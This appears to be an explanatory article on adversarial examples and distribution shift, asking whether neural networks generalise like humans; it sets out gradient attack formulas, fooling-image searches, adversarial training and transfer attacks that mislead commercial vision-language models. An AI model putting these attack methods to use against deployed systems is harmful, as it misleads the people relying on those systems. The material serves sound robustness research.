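# Adversarial examples and distribution shift as tests of whether neural networks generalise like humans

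## The argument and its terms

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than following rules written by its designers. To teach it to recognise images, designers give it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Such networks have matched people on standard tests of image recognition since the 2010s. But they also get some pictures wrong that people find easy, and many researchers take these mistakes as a sign that networks apply what they have learned to new cases differently from people.

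One such picture shows a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the internals of GoogLeNet, a network built at Google, to compute a faint pattern that they added to the photograph. The pattern changed each colour value by at most about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and people still see the same panda. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence according to Buckner (2020) in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

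The other picture is an unaltered photograph of a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted it to ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its five most confident labels for the cow on the beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

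Much stronger systems have since replaced both, but slightly altered pictures still mislead the newer systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got ten commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to describe the wrong scene in 77.1% of attempts on average. In one case from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three recent models, including GPT-5.5, describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

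### Classifiers, test sets and shifted data

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they write a classifier as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}. The input is a picture represented by m numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and k is the number of labels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so m is 150,528.

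To train and test an image classifier, researchers usually split one collection of labelled pictures at random into a training set and a test set. The network learns from the training set, and the researchers then count its mistakes on the new pictures in the test set. Because the split is random, both sets are samples from one distribution. For example, the same animals appear in both with about the same frequency and against the same sorts of background. Generalisation, in the narrow sense used in machine learning, is good performance on such a test set. In a wider sense, it means applying knowledge from particular cases to new ones, wherever the new ones come from. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model learned from and the kind it is tested on. Researchers call the shifted data out-of-distribution, or OOD.

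*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show why the kind of test matters. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the arrangement, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position and ignore shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (classifying by shape, position, or number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and a network using any of them would do well on a test set from the same distribution, so its score would not reveal which rule it had learned.

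The contrast is seldom so clean with real photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures taken by the same cameras on other days, and in 41% of pictures from nine cameras at new locations in the same region. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have contributed, as with the beach, but the error still rose from 8% to just under 20% when each picture was cropped to the animal, so the scenery outside the crop cannot explain all of the loss. Beery and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy a person would lose by moving to the new cameras. Many of the animals are hard for anyone to make out, and biologists who label such pictures often check a neighbouring frame for help.

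*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) describes a later case in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, which takes pictures and text. GPT-4V mistakes a cat in a wildlife-camera photograph for a bobcat, and lists the surroundings among its reasons, after the ears and the tail. LLaVA, a rival model, identifies the cat correctly. One picture proves little, and a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what caused it.

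### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately constructed to make a model give a wrong answer, often by a small change to an ordinary input. Let x be a picture with the correct label y, and let δ be the change, a list of m numbers to add to the m numbers of x. The changed picture is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget ε if

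f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ is a single number that measures the size of the whole change. Most papers use one of two norms. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one value. The Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to m dimensions.

In a picture of only four values, the change δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02, 0) has a max norm of 0.02 and a Euclidean length of √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. The change (0.03, 0, 0, 0) has the same Euclidean length but a max norm of 0.03. The two measures can differ much more in a full-sized picture. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01 is hard to see and has a max norm of 0.01, but its Euclidean length is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 has a Euclidean length of only 1, though a sharp-eyed viewer might notice the dot. A budget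 is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified, and neither norm measures what people notice.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of digital images rather than by human eyesight. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argue that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to a change that alters every value by less than that. Szegedy and colleagues had used Euclidean length and approached the problem in reverse, choosing a wrong label and then looking for the shortest change that would produce it.

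The formal condition for an adversarial example does not mention human perception. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. An adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake, and the definition does not require that the model disagree with people or that the change be invisible to them. If it required either, an adversarial example for people would be impossible by definition, because a person's answer cannot deviate from human answers in the required way, and a change that alters what someone reports seeing is not invisible. Their clearest illustration is arithmetic. A model asked whether a number is prime should give the right answer, whatever a hurried person would say. Whether the same pictures fool both people and networks therefore has to be tested by experiment, and Elsayed and colleagues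 went on to do so.

Many papers still use the other wording. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, requires a natural-looking input in its definition and adds that the two pictures can look identical to the human eye. Requiring them to look identical makes it true by definition that people and networks differ on these inputs.

Human judgement still enters through y, the correct label. It can't be calculated from the photograph, so Elsayed and colleagues use the label people gave the unchanged picture and assume that a small change doesn't alter the true class. That assumption is safe for the panda but becomes less safe as ε grows, because a large enough change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, in which case the network is right to change its answer.

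### From different errors to different concepts

The argument that networks generalise unlike people runs in four steps:

1. On familiar data, networks and people are about equally accurate.
2. On constructed or shifted data, they make different errors.
3. Therefore they rely on different features, a feature being any pattern in the input that a learner uses to decide.
4. Therefore networks extend their concepts to new cases in a different way from people.

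The argument includes equal accuracy because people can wrongly take it to mean that a network uses the same strategy as they do. Geirhos and colleagues call this mistake the same strategy assumption. For example, if a network recognises objects as well as people do, they may assume that it also goes by shape. The stars and moons example shows how that assumption can fail. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, add that easy pictures are poorly suited to revealing a difference, because networks and people make so few errors on them that there is little to compare.

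The remaining steps make increasingly strong claims, each with a different kind of evidence. The weakest claim, the *error claim*, is that people and networks get different items wrong. One can check it by giving both the same items and comparing their answers.

The *feature claim* is that people and networks rely on different patterns in the input. Counting errors is not enough to show this, because two observers who use the same patterns can still fail on different pictures if one is in a hurry or needs more evidence before answering "dog". To support the feature claim, an experimenter has to change a particular pattern and see whose answers change with it, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they moved the stars.

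The strongest claim is the *extension claim*, that networks generalise from familiar cases to new ones in a different way from humans. Buckner connects it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman defined to mean green before some future time t, or blue after it. The evidence fits both words equally well, yet people expect the next emerald to be green, even after t, so something other than the evidence makes them favour "green". Buckner reports Quine's answer that evolution shaped human senses to find some similarities natural and to pass over others. On the extension claim, networks given the same evidence would generalise from different similarities.

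Evidence that a network and a person use different features is not enough to establish the extension claim. A network may look for grass because nearly all the cows in its training set stood on grass, and a person with only that history might do the same. The difference may also come from the eye, which, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so some patterns never reach the brain. Testing the extension claim on its own would require giving both learners the same eyes and the same past, which nobody can fully do. Xu and colleagues note that people have no finite, controlled training set, so it is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for them.

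Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish three meanings of "generalisation": the process of forming a rule from examples, the product of that process (the rule itself), and the application of the rule to new data. They hold that people and machines use different processes and so arrive at different products, which generalise differently. They cite adversarial attacks as a prominent example of machine behaviour that departs from human expectation. Their account, which runs from process to behaviour, may well be correct about causes. But someone who starts from the errors has to infer the process from the rule's behaviour on new data, and more than one process can lead to the same behaviour.

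### Who has drawn the conclusion

Szegedy and colleagues wrote cautiously of "intrinsic blind spots" and left open how pictures that look just like ordinary ones can confuse a network that generalises well. They guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, yet lie close to virtually every ordinary picture. They compared the network's answers with the correct labels and ran no experiment on people.

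A year later Goodfellow and colleagues went further. Their results suggested to them that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They likened the networks to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring data. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared them to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Both comparisons include the feature claim and add the judgement that the network's features are the wrong ones. Beery and colleagues likewise suspected that current algorithms relied mostly on rote pattern-matching and had not abstracted visual concepts. They based this suspicion partly on anecdotal evidence and gave it as a motive for their wildlife-camera study before presenting the results.

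Geirhos and colleagues state the extension claim directly when they say that human and machine vision both generalise, but "very differently". Besides failures to recognise objects, they cite networks that label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, though the patterns resemble nothing in the training set and no person would call them guitars. Such a network has extended its concept a long way, in a direction nobody intended. This is better evidence for the extension claim than a failure to recognise a cow, which might only show that the network had too little information. The guitar example still does not separate the effects of the learner's preferences from those of its training data.

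Buckner is more cautious about judging networks defective where they differ from people. Some of the patterns that networks use and people cannot perceive may be real regularities that are useful for prediction, and others may be artefacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. Until researchers can tell which are which, they cannot conclude that a difference from people is a defect. Xu and colleagues make a claim only about features. They found no model whose errors agree with people's as closely as people's errors agree with one another's, and infer that people share more visual features with one another than with any of the models.

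Some writers on AI safety treat adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence that AI systems have alien concepts. They infer that passing the bar exam, or a record of apparently honest behaviour, is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. This inference depends on the extension claim or something close to it. According to one reply, the failures come instead from the way a network takes in its input. If so, engineers may be able to repair them, and a misclassified image of a panda gives much less reason to expect failures elsewhere.

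## Searching for inputs that a network gets wrong

An attacker has to search the changes within the budget for one that makes an image classifier give a wrong label. Trying changes at random almost never works, so most attackers use the network's gradient.

The gradient is normally used to train networks. Designers define a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with internal numbers θ gives the correct label y of a picture x a low probability. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each number in θ, and the training program then changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same procedure but holds θ fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to changes in the picture. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each colour value in the picture. An entry is positive if raising that value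 slightly would increase the loss, and negative if lowering it would. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 entries.

### The first attacks

To find the shortest change that would produce their chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the δ that minimises

c‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, l),

where c sets the price of a larger change and every value of the altered picture has to stay between 0 and 1. They used a general-purpose method that takes many gradient steps per picture. With it they got AlexNet, a well-known network trained on the 1.3 million photographs of the ImageNet collection, to label a range of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples the typical change to a colour value was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They also compared constructed changes with random ones on handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make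 the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while much fainter constructed changes brought accuracy down to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a far cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which they used on the panda:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The formula uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every colour value up or down by exactly ε. This makes sense under the max norm because moving one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

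Simple arithmetic shows why so faint a pattern can have so large an effect. Take a classifier much simpler than GoogLeNet, which decides between "panda" and "gibbon" by multiplying each colour value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The score is s = w · x, and a positive score means panda. Adding δ to the picture changes the score by w · δ. The attacker does the most damage by moving each value against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of all the weights' sizes. With 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, that comes to

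150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 2.95 means 95% confidence in "panda", and a score of −2.95 means 95% confidence in "gibbon". The attack changes the score from 2.95 to −2.95 by moving each value one step.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction in which each value moves. Every value still moves by 1/255, but most of the effects cancel, and the typical movement of the score is only

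√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The classifier remains 95% confident in "panda", to within a tenth of a percentage point. The chosen pattern is √150,528, or about 388, times as effective as the random one. Random noise would have to be 388 times as strong to move the score as far, which is more than the full range from black to white. So a classifier can be almost unaffected by random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to an ordinary picture, which testing with random noise would never reveal. The ratio also grows with the number of values, so an attacker can do more with a larger picture.

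The gradient of a deep network changes with the picture, unlike that of a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are still close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and they took the success of their one-step attack as support. Other researchers explain the vulnerability differently. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 made a purely linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, a related network got 87.15% wrong.

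A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see a change of that size. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST digits are essentially black on white, or the reverse, and that people read the altered ones without difficulty. An even simpler experiment bears more directly on the feature claim. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, and the attack raised it to 99%. They could not see any relation between the pattern the attack added and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

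### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would classify as, for example, a starfish or a baseball, without starting from an ordinary picture. Most of their searches did not use the gradient. In these, a program kept, for each ImageNet label, the image that had so far received the highest confidence from AlexNet. It repeatedly copied one of these images with random mutations, showed the copy to AlexNet, and replaced the stored image for any label on which the copy scored higher.

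When the program mutated pixels one by one, it produced images like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence over the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, though for 45 labels the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. A second version mutated a small formula that generates the image, a method that tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Against networks that classify handwritten digits, both versions reached a median of 99.99% within 200 rounds.

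The images from the second version are odd but seldom arbitrary. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeats, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. They inferred that the network relied on small and middle-sized patterns and gave little weight to how the parts of an object fit together, since extra copies of a part, such as a pair of ears, make an image less like a real animal. This is some evidence about the network's features, because they changed a particular pattern and measured the effect, but they did not run the same test on people.

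AlexNet also had no "none of these" option. It had to divide its confidence among 1,000 labels for any picture, although it didn't have to put 99% on one of them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) argue that because designers train such networks to tell classes of object from one another, and not from arbitrary non-objects, a fooling image is a less direct test of where a network draws the line between two categories. Even random noise, with no search, can produce confident errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, it confidently named an object 93.4% of the time, and about half of those answers were "frog".

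Adding a label for fooling images helped with ImageNet but not with handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network 15 times on the images that had fooled its predecessors, and the search still found new ones that fooled it with 99.99% confidence. With ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network seems to have learned to detect how the images were drawn, because it also gave the new label to 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred on a website, using the same kind of formula, until they looked like something recognisable.

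### Transfer between models

An adversarial example often fools networks other than the one it was made against, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples made against a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other less than 10% of the time, but magnifying the changes raised the rate to between about 20% and 50%. Nguyen and colleagues found that fooling images also transfer. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, while chance agreement among 1,000 labels would be rare.

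Different models tend to make the same mistake on the same adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool their maxout network, then tested a linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Averaging several networks therefore gives little protection. An ensemble of twelve networks got 91.1% of adversarial examples wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

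An attack made for one network can also fool another, which would be unlikely if each network had its own random quirks. This transfer suggests that networks learn similar things from similar data, including whatever the attack exploits. It also means that an attacker does not need access to the target's internals. An image made to fool a public network may also fool a private one, and the recent attacks on commercial models rely on this.

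### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary images of digits and images altered by their own attack, which they regenerated as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same strength left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as expected from the arithmetic above.

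Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of this training precisely:

minimise over θ the average, over pictures x with labels y, of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst change to this picture that the budget allows. The designer solves the outer minimum by finding internal numbers that keep the loss low even under that change. A network whose loss stayed near zero under the worst changes to a set of pictures would have no adversarial examples within the budget for those pictures, whatever method the attacker used.

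Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and moves the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures and reached nearly the same loss every time, which suggests that much worse points are hard to find but does not rule them out. Networks trained on the one-step attack at large budgets learned to classify the examples it produced but had no resistance to PGD. A low error rate against the attack used in training can therefore be weak evidence that a network resists other attacks.

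Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 45.8% when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made using a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% on those made using a copy with no adversarial training. They concluded that secure networks were "within reach".

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

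Nine years later they are closer but still some way off. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a budget. Any measured value is an upper bound, because someone may yet find a better attack, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem by running the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every network and by lowering a network's score when someone breaks it with an attack designed for it.

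The table gives the state of the art with some earlier and weaker networks for comparison. All budgets are in the max norm.

| Network | Test and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD only) | Mądry and colleagues |
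| Most robust on the leaderboard | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Most robust on the leaderboard | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The leaderboard figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which found in July 2026 that the newest network listed dated from 2024. Reznik and colleagues' figures come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, so the small difference between the last two rows isn't meaningful. Even the best ImageNet network drops from about 80% accuracy to about 60% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 1.6% of its range.

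Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, and none matched the best ordinary network on the same test. At the budgets in the table, they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10-style pictures and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy on adversarial examples, and the curves levelled off near 90%. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some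 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

In a small check with people, they also found that about a tenth of the pictures altered to fool their best network no longer fitted the original label. The leaderboard still counts a changed answer on such a picture as an error. Since a change of 8/255 can alter the true class of some tiny pictures, a score of 100% is the wrong target.

### Large vision-language models

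A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can describe a picture in sentences. The best ones are far more capable than any classifier in the table, but image attacks still work on them. Attackers usually have no access to the internals of commercial models, so they rely on transfer. They typically choose a second scene, adjust a picture until several public image-recognition networks represent it as that scene, and then ask the commercial model to describe the picture.

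*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that its method, M-Attack, succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o and 78% with Gemini 2.0, but on far fewer with Claude 3.5. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), M-Attack succeeded only 24% of the time against the newer GPT-6 Luna. The same paper introduces an improved version that succeeded against that model 76% of the time, and up to 83% when it used a different set of public models, so much of the apparent gain in robustness was resistance to the older attack. The improved version reached 95% or more on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

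These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. The usual criterion is an automatic score for how closely the model's description matches the scene the attacker wanted. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 70% at the loosest threshold to 7% at the strictest, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash at the strictest threshold. So the attacks often move a description partway towards the wrong scene, but much less often replace the scene completely. The wording of the request matters far less. Across four ways of asking for a description, a variant of the attack succeeded on GPT-5 in 90% to 93% of cases.

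Small open models are vulnerable too. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), one of them describes an altered picture of a military tank as an ambulance. Attacks generally succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which resisted small changes fairly well, became increasingly vulnerable. None of this work gives a robust accuracy comparable to the figures in the table, because the attackers looked for a specific wrong description and mostly had no access to the target model's gradient, which would probably have improved their results.

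### The untested half of the comparison

Attacks show that a very small change to an ordinary picture can change a network's answer. To conclude that networks generalise differently from people, we also need evidence that the same change leaves people's answers unchanged, and the early studies did not test any people. Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that people can read the altered digits, and Nguyen and colleagues' claim that their images are unrecognisable, are based on how the pictures looked to the researchers themselves. They are probably right about most of these pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues' check shows that such judgements can be wrong when the changes are larger.

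An attacker can use the gradient of a network, or of a similar network, to find the worst of an enormous number of possible changes to a picture. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the picture's 150,528 colour values, so nobody has searched for the worst change for a person in the same way. A picture designed to fool AlexNet is therefore a much easier test for a person than one designed to fool that person would be. Salvatore and colleagues qualify their claim that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision by adding "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". Experimenters can test this weaker claim by showing the pictures to people.

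## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

An attacker can use the gradient to find a small change that makes a network misclassify a picture, but this doesn't explain why such a small change exists for almost every picture. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the answer affects what we can conclude about generalisation from these errors.

Adversarial examples may result from a flaw in fitting. A network might learn to recognise cats much as people do but also pick up accidental quirks, because it had too few pictures or fitted them too closely. An attack that exploits a quirk reveals little about how the network classifies ordinary cats, and more data or better training might remove the quirk. Alternatively, photographs of cats may contain faint patterns that really distinguish them from photographs of dogs, and networks may use these patterns while people don't. Networks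 would then classify ordinary pictures partly by features that people don't use, and more training of the usual kind wouldn't change this, because those features help them classify the pictures correctly.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks do use such patterns, and devised an experiment to show it.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

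Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Its robust usefulness is the average of

min y · f(x + δ), where the minimum is over all changes δ within the budget.

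Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.9 for one feature and that an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. It still averages at least 0.8 under attack, so the feature is robust. If the average for a second feature is 0.6 and the attacker can lower it by 1, it falls to −0.4 under attack and the feature points to the wrong class. The second feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

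A small example shows why a classifier might even rely mainly on the fragile feature. Let each picture have only two values. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both follow bell curves and vary independently, the first value alone identifies the animal 84.1% of the time and the second 97.7%. The best classifier adds the first value to 200 times the second, answers "cat" if the total is positive, and is right 98.7% of the time. For an average cat the total is

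1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5.

If an attacker lowers the second value by 0.04, the total becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier outputs "dog". Lowering the first value by 0.04 would have reduced the total by only 0.04.

The second value is the better evidence, and the classifier is right to use it. The classifier is fragile only because a change of 0.04 counts as equally small in both values under the attacker's budget, although the second hardly varies among cats. Ilyas and colleagues proved similar results for bell-shaped data and concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since people choose which changes count as small. The example also suggests why adversarial training reduces accuracy. A classifier that had to ignore the second value would lose almost 15 percentage points. This loss isn't inevitable, because Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a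 classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

### Training on relabelled images

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each training picture, choose a new class and search for a small change that makes the network give that class.
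3. Label the altered picture with the new class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is equivalent to changing a typical colour value by about two of the 255 steps in an image file. To a person, the altered training set looks like the original with the wrong labels.

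In one version the new class was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule, which might turn every bird into a "cat" and every cat into a "deer". Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
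| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A person who learned the ten classes from the fixed-rule set would get nearly every test picture wrong, because they would learn that the animals that look like cats are called deer. The new network got 43.7% right, although none of its training pictures were correctly labelled.

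In that training set, the pictures labelled "cat" show birds. Only the faint change connects them with cats, so it must contain some pattern that unaltered photographs of cats contain too. On many test pictures, the new network gave this pattern more weight than the visible animal, which the training labels had linked to the wrong answer. If the attack had only exploited accidental quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned patterns that were useless on new photographs.

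In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training and recorded its internal response to each training picture. They then adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced the same response. The resulting pictures should mostly contain patterns that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them without adversarial examples had good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. When they used an ordinary network to build the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training pictures therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

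The same account explains transfer, since a change that reverses a fragile pattern can fool any network that has learned that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the first network.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment and published six replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators who were sceptical at first independently reran the relabelling experiment and got the same effect. The disagreement was about how to interpret that effect.

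The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He reasoned that an ordinary attack on a picture of a dog, with "plane" as the target, might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding any such real evidence, he trained ten further networks on the same task. He then searched for changes that made the target network answer "plane" while the other ten still answered "dog", by minimising

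J(target network, x + δ, "plane") + the average of J(other network, x + δ, "dog").

He used these changes to repeat the fixed-rule experiment. In the table, the "attacker's label" is the wrong class the attack aimed for. The last two columns describe a network trained on the altered pictures and tested on ordinary ones. The "shifted label" is the one a person would learn from such a training set, for example "deer" for a cat.

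| Attack | Attacker's label, original network | Attacker's label, separately trained network | Correct label after retraining | Shifted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

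Nakkiran's examples fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another one. A network trained on them learned to call cats deer, as a person would have. So adversarial examples with no useful pattern also exist within the same budget, and finding an adversarial example near a picture doesn't by itself show that a network relies on unfamiliar evidence. Even with the ordinary attack under the max norm, the retrained network followed the visible object more often than the faint pattern.

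Nakkiran also built a data set with no faint patterns, which gave a clear case of adversarial examples caused by a flaw in fitting. Each picture was all black or all white with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. After one pass through the data it was robust, but once it had fitted nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture.

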